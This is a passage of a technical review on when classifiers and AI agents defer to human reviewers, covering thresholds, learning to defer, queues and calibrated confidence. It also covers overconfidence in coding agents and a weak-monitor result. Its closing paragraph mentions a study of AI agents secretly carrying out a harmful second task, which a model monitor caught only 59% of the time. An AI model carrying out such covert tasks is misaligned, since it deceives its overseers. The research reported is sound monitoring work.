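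Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, study this arrangement with a lower and an upper threshold and a fixed number of reviews. If all errors are equally serious, the cases most worth reviewing are those closest to 50%, because a review there prevents an error about half the time. The best band differs for a team that wants a high F1 score, which combines missed positives and false alarms. The automatic cutoff that maximizes F1 is half the F1 score it achieves, so it is never above 50%, and the review band may be lopsided. In simulations with 10,000 cases, lowering the lower threshold recovered more true positives, while moving the upper one made little difference. The simulations assumed calibrated scores and perfect reviewers, so they show the most that review could achieve.

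Unequal costs can also make it worthwhile to change the machine's answers before calling anyone in. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, used a classifier that predicts from weather and river flow whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. They chose illustrative costs of 100 for missing a warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of "safe" should then go to a person if its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a prediction of "warm" only if it is above 33%. They compared several policies on 1,208 days:

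| Policy | Share of days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's usual answers | 0% | about 2.6 |
| Answers adjusted for the costs | 0% | 0.596 |
| Deferral by a learned estimate of error | 44% | 0.567 |
| Deferral by the classifier's own confidence | 31% | 0.416 |

Most of the saving came from answering "warm" more readily, which requires no reviewers. The learned estimate combined six kinds of signal, including disagreement between models and distance from the training data. It ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's confidence (AUROC 0.889 versus 0.869), but it cost more to use. Applying the 1% threshold required it to distinguish very small risks, but its training data contained only about 100 errors. It beat raw confidence on six of 12 other classifiers, and so did a recalibrated confidence score. For a classifier that is already well calibrated, a plain confidence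 rule is probably a better starting point.

Yu and colleagues also simulated reviewers who make mistakes. Because missed warm days were penalized so heavily, the learned policy deferred many days on which the classifier was very likely right, and the classifier's accuracy on the deferred days was about 93%. Reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered the whole system's accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

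### Learning who is better at what

Using a single value of *a* assumes that a reviewer is equally good at everything. Learning to defer drops that assumption. Most systems since Madras and colleagues' follow the design in Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020).

The design adds one output to an ordinary classifier. A classifier for comments would have the outputs "abusive", "harmless" and "defer", and it would choose the largest. Each training case needs the true label and the answer that the person gave. If q stands for the softmax probabilities of the outputs, the loss on a case is:

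loss = −ln q(true label) − ln q(defer), with the second term included only if the person was right

Training always pushes up the output for the true label. When the person was right, it also pushes up the output for "defer", and the two compete. Let a be the person's chance of being right on a particular case. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the output for each label settles at that label's probability divided by 1 + a, and the output for "defer" at a/(1 + a).

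Suppose a comment has a 70% chance of being abusive, and a moderator has a 90% chance of judging it correctly. The outputs settle at 0.7/1.9 = 0.37 for "abusive", 0.3/1.9 = 0.16 for "harmless" and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 for "defer", so the comment goes to the moderator. All three have the same divisor, so "defer" is the largest exactly when the moderator is more likely to be right than the machine. This version has no penalty for using a moderator's time, but a designer can add one for each review.

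A simpler method is to train one model to label the cases and another to predict when the person will be right, and then compare the two. With unlimited data and flexible models, this leads to the same decisions. However, the labeling model learns without accounting for the person's strengths. Suppose an expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the labeling model is too simple to fit both. It may fit neither group if it is trained alone, but training it together with the deferral decision lets it concentrate on the group where the expert needs help.

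Mozannar and Sontag found that joint training had the largest advantage over two separate models when data was scarce. In one test, a simulated expert classified five of ten kinds of image perfectly and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, the whole system was 70.1% accurate with joint training and 62.3% accurate with two separate models.

Another simulation used crowdworkers' answers to the same kind of images to model a more realistic person, who was right about 95% of the time.

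| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Machine's accuracy on the cases it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% |
| Two separate models | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% |

The joint system made fewer errors, but it deferred 48% of the images instead of 21%. That is 28 extra reviews per 100 images to prevent 1.2 errors. At these settings, it would be cheaper only if an error cost more than about 23 reviews. Training with a cost for each review would change the balance between errors and reviews, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better for a company that pays its reviewers.

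Choosing who decides can also change which people are affected by the errors. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on tweets with a simulated expert who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. The share of harmless tweets that were flagged differed between the two groups by 0.226 for the classifier alone, 0.03 for the expert, and 0.449 for the system that compared two separate models. Combining a fair reviewer with a classifier can therefore make a system less fair than either one alone, and joint training didn't significantly reduce the gap.

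The main practical obstacle is collecting people's answers, because standard training requires every expert's answer on every training case, including cases that nobody would ever send to that expert. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs fewer answers. For each training case, it picks one expert at random and is more likely to request an answer when the routing rules still under consideration disagree about that expert. It then gives more weight to answers that it was unlikely to request, so that the sample stays representative. The method matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the expert queries, but it still requires the true label of every training case.

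With little data, learning to defer can do much worse than a confidence rule. Yu and colleagues trained two learning-to-defer models on 707 days of river data with a simulated expert who was right 90% of the time. Their daily costs were 1.048 and 1.310, compared with 0.416 for the confidence rule. But both models kept the classifier fixed, so they couldn't benefit from training the classifier together with the deferral decision.

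### When the person sees something the system does not

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the rejector, the part that chooses who decides, minimizes errors if and only if it can separate the cases where the person is more likely to be right from the cases where the machine is. It doesn't have to estimate the person's exact chance of being right on each case. Giving the rejector the machine's output as an input also helps. Madras and colleagues did this, but most later systems have not.

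The requirement may be impossible to meet if the person has information that the system lacks. Suppose a group of comments look alike to the system, and the machine is right on 80% of them. Half are replies in a longer conversation, which the moderator can read but the system can't. The moderator is right on 95% of the replies and 55% of the other comments, or 75% overall, so the rejector does best by keeping every comment for the machine, with an accuracy of 80%. If it could identify the replies and send only those to the moderator, accuracy would be 87.5%. Telling the system whether a comment is a reply would close this gap, but more training data of the same kind can't.

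This is a problem for learning to defer, because private information is also the main reason to involve a person. If a machine made the best possible use of everything the system sees, only someone who saw more could beat it. At the other extreme, as a rejector gets better at predicting exactly when a person will be right, it captures more of what that person contributes, and the person may become unnecessary.

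Nalisnick and colleagues therefore favor combining the two judgements when the person has a lot of extra information. The person's answer then carries some of that information into the result, and nobody has to predict in advance when it will be useful. But combining judgements doesn't save labor the way deferral does. Their theorem about rejectors assumes that both the person and the machine are calibrated, and they didn't test it on decisions by real people.

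### Leaving the decision to a language model

Many companies don't set a threshold for their AI agents. They tell the agent to ask when it is unsure, which leaves the language model to weigh the costs. The implicit thresholds in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment show how eight models weigh the costs by default. Each model's implicit threshold is the stated accuracy of the prediction rule at which the model escalated half the time. If a model were following the rule 1 − r/e, its threshold would also imply a cost for errors.

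| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | no finite value |

These figures are rough because some models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose. Still, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which come from the same company, differ by 38 points, and neither size nor model family predicts the threshold.

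The researchers then removed the accuracy information and used how often each model escalated to infer its estimate of its own accuracy on groups of similar cases, such as loan applicants with high credit scores. Models were overconfident in 201 (66%) of the 304 pairs of model and group. Averages could hide such errors. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on abusive comments.

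Stating in the prompt how much worse a wrong answer is than escalating helped some models. The researchers told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. The table gives the share of decisions that matched this threshold.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
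| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked better still. Trained on worked examples that computed the expected cost step by step, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly almost every time, even on film preferences, which were not in its training data. But the prompts still gave the accuracy of the prediction rule. When the prompts left this out, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and at a cost ratio of 4 it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. Fine-tuning had taught the model the arithmetic, which a line of ordinary code could do, but not how to estimate its own accuracy.

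A different experiment suggests keeping the threshold outside the model. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let ten models from 2025 answer or decline hard exam questions. A right answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost a stated penalty of up to 100 points. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. The models answered almost everything regardless of the penalty, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide. The researchers then ignored the models' choices and applied the threshold to the confidence the models had stated. At penalties of 10 or more, this improved every model's average score on the hardest questions. On a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten scores were still negative, so every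 model would have done better by declining every question. An external threshold can make decisions reflect the penalty, but it can't correct stated confidence that is far too high.

Models may still use their confidence when they decide whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that, compared with other factors such as a question's difficulty, GPT-4o's confidence was about ten times as strong a predictor of whether it would decline to answer. The model shifted gradually from answering to declining as its confidence fell. This is compatible with the earlier finding if models act on their confidence but hardly move their threshold when the stakes change.

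Another option is to train a separate model to decide which answers to release. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, did this for Qwen3-14B, using 8,000 of its trivia answers, each marked right or wrong. They compared this selector with a calibrated confidence score from the original model, at thresholds of 65% and 85%. The selector released answers to 30.9% of the questions, compared with 20.2% for the confidence score, and 14.5% of its released answers were wrong, compared with 23.0%. Training the answering model itself by reinforcement learning gave no consistent gain, though each run used only 504 questions. On a second set of questions, the selector again beat the confidence score but did worse than releasing nothing. A company would need to test such a selector on its own cases before relying on it.

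### Fitting the threshold to the staff

The cost rules assume that a reviewer is available for every case worth deferring. If each review takes six minutes, the 2,000 cases in the example take 200 hours a day, or 25 eight-hour shifts with no breaks between cases. If the company has 20 shifts and wants reviewers busy 90% of the time, it can review 1,440 cases a day. The engineer can sort a typical day's scores and set the threshold just above the 1,440th lowest.

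With perfect reviewers and the same costs as before, each review saves 0.4 × 8 − 1 = 2.2 in the 60% group and 0.76 in the 78% group, but loses 0.2 in the 90% group. The 1,440 reviews would cover the whole 60% group and 640 cases from the 78% group, for a total cost of about 4,986. Yu and colleagues prove that returns always diminish in this way if the system reviews the cases with the largest savings first. Even if the company could staff 3,000 reviews, it should stop at 2,000, because the rest would cost more than they saved.

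Review does not always help most in the cases where the model is least confident, since reviewers may do badly on them too. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues for ranking cases by how likely the answer is to be wrong, whether a reviewer could fix it, how much harm the error would do and what the review would cost. When each reviewer has a separate workload limit, the system also has to decide who gets which case. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) studies how to learn what each person or model is good at within such limits.

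Even when there are enough reviewers on average, cases may have to wait. Suppose one reviewer takes cases in order, the cases arrive at random, and the review times vary randomly around six minutes. The load is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. In the standard model of such a queue, the average number of cases waiting or under review is load/(1 − load). A new case has to wait for all of them, and each takes one average review time, so the mean wait before its own review starts is:

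mean wait = load / (1 − load) × average review time

| Load | Cases per hour | Mean wait, in review times | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 1 | 6 minutes |
| 80% | 8 | 4 | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 9 | 54 minutes |
| 95% | 9.5 | 19 | 1 hour 54 minutes |

Near full load, a small change in the threshold has a large effect on waiting time. Going from 9 to 9.5 deferred cases an hour more than doubles the wait, and at 10 an hour the queue keeps growing. The waits would be half as long if every review took exactly six minutes, and longer if cases arrived in bursts. At 90% load, a case waits about 4 minutes on average when ten reviewers share one queue, compared with 54 minutes when each has a separate queue.

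Where delay matters, the r in the cost rules should include both the deferred case's own wait and the wait it adds for the cases behind it. With one reviewer at 90% load, an extra case waits 9 review times and adds about 90 to the combined wait of the cases behind it. At 50% load, it waits 1 and adds 2. A deferral that is worthwhile on a quiet morning may therefore not be worthwhile on a busy afternoon. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the cost of deferring as changing with the backlog.

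## How confidence scores fail

A system that defers by confidence never calls in a person for a high-scoring error, and the usual tests of a score can miss this problem. Suppose the only change to the original 10,000 cases is that the machine now reports 88% confidence on the 1,200 it gets right 78% of the time. These cases pass the 87.5% threshold, so the machine decides them alone and 264 errors go unreviewed. The expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.012, because the 10-point gap affects just 12% of the cases, and AUROC stays at 0.81. If an error costs as much as eight reviews, the daily cost rises from the equivalent of 4,560 reviews to 5,472.

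The reviewers wouldn't notice the errors either, because they now receive only the 60% group, where the score is accurate. In their records, the system appears to work as intended. To find the errors, someone must also check a random sample of the answers the machine released.

### Agents that expect to succeed

The gaps can be much larger in AI agents. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 programming tasks to agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each task required changing an average of 107 lines across about four files of existing software, and automatic tests checked whether the changes worked. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the probability of success. It could read the code but not run it. The researchers collected estimates before the work began, at three points during it,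 and after it was finished.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average prediction after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Predictions made after the work were 34 to 55 points too high on average. An engineer could correct the average by recalibrating, but a more serious problem is that the AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.58, barely above chance. Failed attempts got nearly the same scores as successful ones, so no threshold could separate them. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

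For all three models, estimates made before the work began ranked the tasks slightly better than estimates made afterward, even though the estimating agent had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. When the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the first estimate was 45%, because the solution depended on an exact internal name that the agent could not look up. The estimate rose to 82% after the agent wrote a plausible solution, which failed. The explanation is tentative because, with only 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC were not statistically significant.

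Confidence usually fell during the work, dropping in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter point, below its actual success rate. These drops were a poor signal for calling in a person, because confidence fell by similar amounts whether the run succeeded or failed. For Claude, it fell slightly more in the successful runs (46 points versus 38). A rule that called in a person whenever confidence dropped would interrupt nearly all of Claude's runs, including the successful ones. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work.

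The researchers also told the estimating agent to look for bugs before giving a number. This reduced expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, and raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. In one case, a one-line change to a library website failed. The agent gave it an 85% chance of success in an ordinary review, but 25% when told to look for bugs, because it found that a later step would drop the new information.

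For GPT, however, looking for bugs lowered the estimates by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 points on failed ones, so it added almost no information about which tasks had succeeded. Platt scaling made the ordinary estimates much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01. But since those estimates barely separated success from failure, the rescaled scores must be close to 35% for nearly every task. Looking for bugs may have added real information for the other two models. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's fell by 16 on failures and 8 on successes, though neither difference was statistically significant. Even with the bug-finding prompt, average predictions remained 20 to 40 points too high.

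The models often agreed on wrong predictions, so agreement was not a good reason to skip review. Before starting work, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When they looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

Newer models have since replaced all three. A model that solves more tasks would have a smaller gap between its estimates and its results even if the estimates stayed the same, but it wouldn't necessarily be better at telling which tasks it will solve and which it will fail.

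The same overconfidence appears outside programming. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tested agents on online shopping, simulated household chores and copies of 11 real websites. Two more tests used shopping and household requests, half of which had important details removed. GPT-5.1 agents were overconfident in all five tests, with ECE between 0.24 and 0.66.

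Matsnev also points out that a single score mixes two problems. An agent's confidence may be low because the task is hard or because the request is unclear, as with "find me a shirt", which leaves out the size and color. An expert might help with a hard task, but only the user can clarify the request. Matsnev therefore had agents report the two kinds of uncertainty separately and ask the user when the request seemed unclear. This raised the F1 score for spotting unclear requests by an average of about 0.28 across five models, compared with using a single confidence score. But GPT-5.1 still missed about half of the unclear household requests and nearly 90% of the unclear shopping requests. The average success rate across all tests fell slightly, from 28.6% to 27.0%, perhaps because the extra reporting took up some of the agents' reasoning.

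### Where the overconfidence comes from

Language models are usually better calibrated before post-training than after it. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual token. Like the Brier score, this loss rewards accurate probabilities. Developers then post-train the model to follow instructions, using example answers and reinforcement learning based on people's preferences.

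*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the effect of post-training on six open models, using multiple-choice exam questions. Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.06 to 0.19. Putting the questions in the chat format that these models normally use raised ECE further, to 0.22.

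Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two possible reasons why post-training has this effect. Leng and colleagues found that the reward models used to grade answers during training often favor confident answers, whether or not they are right. Xiao and colleagues attribute the problem to "preference collapse", in which training strengthens the preferred answer and the model gives too little probability to alternatives that may be correct. Both effects could occur in the same model.

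Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They showed each model the same answer twice, once as the model's earlier reply and once as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be right. On average, the stated percentage was 18 points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B. A company could therefore reduce overconfidence without retraining by presenting the model's answer as the user's. In these tests, doing so lowered the ECE of stated percentages by an average of 0.18.

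This bias probably doesn't explain all of the overconfidence in agents. In a smaller, 25-task test, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini judge their own and each other's programming. GPT rated its own work 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's work 19 points higher than its own. The estimates were too high in every combination.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the cause of overconfidence inside two small models with about 3 billion parameters each. Each model answered a factual question and then gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 99. When a model was confident in a wrong answer, the researchers replaced that answer with the correct one and asked for the confidence again. They studied cases where this made the model less confident and traced which internal components accounted for the change.

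Fewer than 0.6% of the connections in each model were enough to reproduce at least 70% of the effect. Removing those connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. The important components were mostly in the middle and later layers, and they were largely the same across different sets of questions. This suggests that the inflated numbers come from a fairly stable mechanism within each model rather than from particular questions.

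The researchers then altered the activity of ten of these components while the model produced its confidence number. On questions about obscure facts, the best settings reduced ECE from 0.49 to 0.11 in one model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the other. This is good evidence that the components raise stated confidence, but weaker evidence that altering them would help a system choose cases for review, because lowering every score toward the model's average accuracy would also reduce ECE.

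### Training agents on the final outcome

One possible reason for these findings is that developers have rarely trained agents to predict whether they will succeed. Most methods train a model's confidence in a single answer or step, but an agent can take many reasonable steps and still fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* describes training an agent to state, at every step, the probability that the whole attempt will succeed. Every step in an attempt gets the same label y, which is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. A stated confidence c earns a reward of 1 − (c − y)², which is based on the Brier score.

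The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. On recorded attempts, training raised AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85.

| Task | Before training | After training | Step number and output length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| Text adventure games | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| Online shopping | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

After training, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence were about 4.3 times as likely as the average step to belong to a successful attempt. The exact form of the confidence reward hardly mattered. In the shopping tests, six versions gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for training without a confidence reward.

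The last column of the table complicates this result. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted outcomes better than the trained agent's confidence scores on two of the three tasks. Failed attempts tend to be longer, so an agent whose score falls over time can appear to foresee failure. After the researchers removed the part of the confidence score that these two factors could explain, its AUROC was 0.63 for chores, 0.68 for games and 0.81 for shopping. The untrained agent's scores were close to chance after the same adjustment, so training did add information beyond step number and output length.

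Matsnev found a more extreme version of this problem. In the household tests, multiplying the confidence scores from every step gave an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, depending on the prompting method. Replacing the scores with random numbers still gave 0.92 to 0.94. A product of numbers below 1 shrinks with each extra step, so the combined score mostly measured the number of steps taken. Such a score has limited use for deferral, because by the time an attempt is long, it is too late to save much of the time that an early call to a person could have saved.

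Tests on live household tasks avoided this problem by including only the first three steps. Training raised AUROC on these steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the reward. Of the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, 49% came from successful attempts before training and 56% to 66% after. Overall, 20% of attempts succeeded. Training didn't reduce the agent's success rate.

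Most of the gain came from distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones. When the agent attempted the same household task several times, training didn't make it measurably better at telling which attempts would fail. In live text adventure games, training did help with this in the first few steps, but the advantage disappeared over the full attempt. This fits Kaddour and colleagues' tentative finding that agents judge a task better before starting it than after seeing a solution. This kind of training may therefore be more useful for deciding at the start whether to give a task to a person than for stopping an attempt that has gone wrong. The experiments don't show whether the method would work as well on larger models.

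### When a higher threshold lowers accuracy

Raising the threshold normally leaves the machine with fewer cases and a higher accuracy on them. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, gives the exact condition for this to hold at every threshold. For any two scores a and b, with a below b:

accuracy of cases scoring from a up to b ≤ accuracy of all cases scoring b or more

Raising the threshold from a to b removes the cases that score between them. The accuracy of the cases accepted at a is a weighted average of the accuracy of the removed cases and that of the remaining ones. If the removed cases are no more accurate than the remaining ones, removing them can't lower the average. So if the condition holds for every a and b, raising the threshold never reduces accuracy. If it fails for some pair, the removed cases are more accurate than the remaining ones, so raising the threshold from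 a to b lowers accuracy.

For example, suppose new slang reduces accuracy to 80% in the group scored at 98% confidence, while the group scored at 90% is still right 90% of the time. A confidence threshold of 80% accepts both groups, with a combined accuracy of 82.5%. Raising the threshold to 95% sends the more accurate group to reviewers and leaves the machine with the group it gets right 80% of the time. An operator who noticed more errors and raised the threshold would therefore make the machine's decisions less accurate.

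The condition allows some groups to be out of order. Suppose instead that only the 90% group changes, dropping to 70% accuracy. It is then less accurate than the 78% group just below it. But raising the threshold to exclude the 78% group still increases accuracy, from 89.3% to 91%, because the large 98% group keeps the average of the remaining groups high.

Doku calls the mathematics straightforward and presents the condition mainly as a test to run before deployment. An engineer can sort checked cases into bands by score and look for a band that is more accurate than the cases above it. Data on hospital stays passed this test. When a model assigned 10,000 stays to 12 care pathways, its accuracy rose from 23% in the lowest of five confidence bands to 94% in the highest. A threshold of 0.6 raised accuracy from 35% to 86%, but the model then decided only 8% of the cases.

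A confidence score can fail a test because its formula is poor, even when the data hasn't changed. In one set of online advertising data, a hand-tuned score was meant to show which visits would lead to a sale, but sales followed 9.3% of the low-confidence visits and 6.9% of the medium-confidence ones. Doku replaced the formula with a statistical model that used the same information, and the sales rate then rose with confidence, from 4.8% for low to 7.6% for medium and 14.5% for high.

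### Missing data and a changed world

Doku argues that the condition is more likely to hold when errors come from missing data than from changes in the world. A film recommender has little data on someone who joined yesterday, and the small number of ratings is a good warning. But the tastes of someone with hundreds of old ratings may have changed, and counting ratings would then give high confidence to an outdated prediction.

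Doku tested this on 100,000 film ratings. In two tests, the recommender had no earlier ratings from certain users or for certain films. In a third, it learned from older ratings and predicted later ones. The confidence score was based on the number of available ratings. The table gives the typical error in stars (the root mean square) after removing the lowest-confidence predictions.

| Share of predictions removed | New users | New films | Later ratings |
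|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.068 | 1.027 |
| 5% | 1.034 | 1.067 | 1.023 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.063 | 1.021 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.063 | 1.028 |
| 20% | 1.015 | 1.062 | 1.034 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.062 | 1.035 |

Each cut reduced the error for new users, and the error also fell slightly for new films. For later ratings, the first cuts helped by removing predictions based on very little data, but further cuts raised the average error of the remaining predictions. After removing 25%, the error was higher than with no cuts.

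Updating the relationship between score and accuracy didn't help. Doku split the later ratings into four blocks and used each block to adjust the scores in the next. With 15% of predictions removed, the average error was 1.032 with these updates and 1.028 without them. Nearly all of that difference came from the first block, which had no earlier block to base adjustments on, and the updates had almost no effect in the other three. Recalibration can't distinguish a user who has changed from one with an equally long history who hasn't.

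Two other signals worked better than counting ratings. Doku trained an ensemble of five recommenders and removed the predictions on which they disagreed most, which reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001 with only one small rise along the way. A score based on how recently the user and film had received ratings gave an error of 1.018 after removing 25% of predictions. Combining recency with rating counts was worse than using recency alone, because the misleading counts dominated the combined score.

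Another approach is to train a second model to predict where the first will make large errors. Doku found that such predictors also became less reliable under all three changes, with AUROC falling from about 0.71 to between 0.61 and 0.62. But on the later ratings, a learned error predictor was still a better guide than rating counts to which predictions to remove.

The distinction between missing data and a changed world seems useful, but the evidence about a changed world is thin. The failure under changing tastes comes from one dataset, where the error rose by only about 0.014 stars from its lowest point. The hospital result shows that the condition can hold in practice but does little to explain why. Measures of missing data explained only 2.4% of the variation in the confidence scores.

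### Switching the deferral rule

Learning to defer has an additional weakness when conditions change, because its estimates of both the machine's and the reviewers' accuracy can become unreliable on unfamiliar cases. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compares it with confidence-based methods on a large eye-care dataset, including cases unlike the training data, and concludes that the confidence-based methods may be a promising choice.

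Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* that a system should switch between deferral rules. They propose two methods for estimating how much of the system's uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data, and report that both beat existing methods on fraud detection. Pearson (2024) describes versions of both in detail in an earlier thesis with the same title.

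The first version gives each case a familiarity score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the classifier's logits by it. This works like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each case. With two labels, a confidence of 90% falls to about 61% if the familiarity score is 0.2. For unfamiliar cases, the system also moves its estimate of each reviewer's accuracy toward that reviewer's overall average. The learning-to-defer step then compares the adjusted estimates.

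The second version switches rules completely, using a form of conformal prediction:

1. For each label, estimate how common similar cases were in the training data.
2. Use separate checked cases to set a minimum familiarity for each label.
3. If a new case falls below the minimum for every label, send it to a person.
4. Otherwise, let learning to defer choose between the machine and the reviewers.

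Pearson tested both versions on synthetic bank account applications that a separate model had flagged as suspicious. To imitate changed conditions, Pearson randomly altered the details in 20% of the test cases. Five simulated experts handled 40% of all cases. A missed fraud cost 1, and rejecting an honest applicant cost about 0.06. These are the average costs per 100 cases:

| Deferral method | Small changes | Medium changes | Large changes |
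|---|---|---|---|
| Switching rules | 5.18 | 5.25 | 4.83 |
| Familiarity-adjusted confidence | 5.17 | 5.41 | 5.48 |
| Ordinary learning to defer | 5.55 | 5.84 | 5.89 |
| Deferring unfamiliar cases only | 5.39 | 5.71 | 5.75 |
| Random deferral | 5.70 | 6.04 | 6.08 |

Switching rules cost 18% less than ordinary learning to defer when the changes were large. The adjusted scores did less well there because the system sometimes still gave unfamiliar cases to the classifier. No single rule was best across a wider set of 500 test conditions. When the changes were milder and experts took at least 40% of the cases, learning to defer beat the simple rule of deferring unfamiliar cases about 94% of the time. With medium or large changes, the simple rule did better about 78% of the time.

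These results probably overstate how well the methods would work at a real bank. The random changes made applications look unusual, and the second method identified almost all of those with the larger changes. But real fraudsters try to make their applications look ordinary. The experts were also simulated, so the test doesn't show how well real investigators handle unfamiliar cases.

A familiarity check would probably not have helped with the film ratings either, because the users and films were already well known. The inputs looked normal, but the right answers had changed. To detect such a change, the system needs recent cases with known outcomes, including some where its confidence was high.

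## What reviewers do with the cases they are sent

Most tests of deferral are simulations. Researchers collect answers from people and from a machine separately, then calculate how the two would have done together under some rule. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* that this assumes people decide deferred cases as they would have with no AI involved. The cost rules for setting a threshold make a similar assumption when they use a single figure for a reviewer's accuracy. In practice, that accuracy can depend on which cases the machine defers, what the screen shows, and what else is in the queue.

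### Cases that are hard for both

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could improve on a strong model across many kinds of work. They gathered 1,886 items from nine sources. Some items tested factual or expert knowledge, and others required reading a long text. In three of the sources, the task was to read a record of an AI assistant's behavior and decide whether the behavior was suspicious. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. At least three people from a pool of 420 recruited online also answered each item. They could search the internet and use AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone.

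The model got 98.3% of one set of factual questions right, so the researchers left that set out. They used 40% of the other items to calibrate the confidence scores and choose thresholds, and the remaining 952 for testing.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, individually | 43.5% |
| People, by majority vote | 49.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.9% |
| Best combination, using confidence | 69.3% |

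The gain of 0.4 percentage points is about four items. The researchers estimated afterward that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, which is only slightly above the 5% chance of a standard significance test finding a difference when none exists. The study therefore can't show whether the combination was better than the model.

There was also little room for improvement. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect choice between them would have scored about 78%. The confidence scores picked out few of these items, and the combined systems left 93% to 99% of all items to the model.

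The scores were least useful for detecting deception. On 191 items from all eight remaining sources, the best confidence score had an AUROC of 0.81, but on the deception tasks every score was close to chance. In one of these tasks, the model had to spot AI agents secretly carrying out a harmful second task. It was right on only 59% of those records, but its confidence stayed high.

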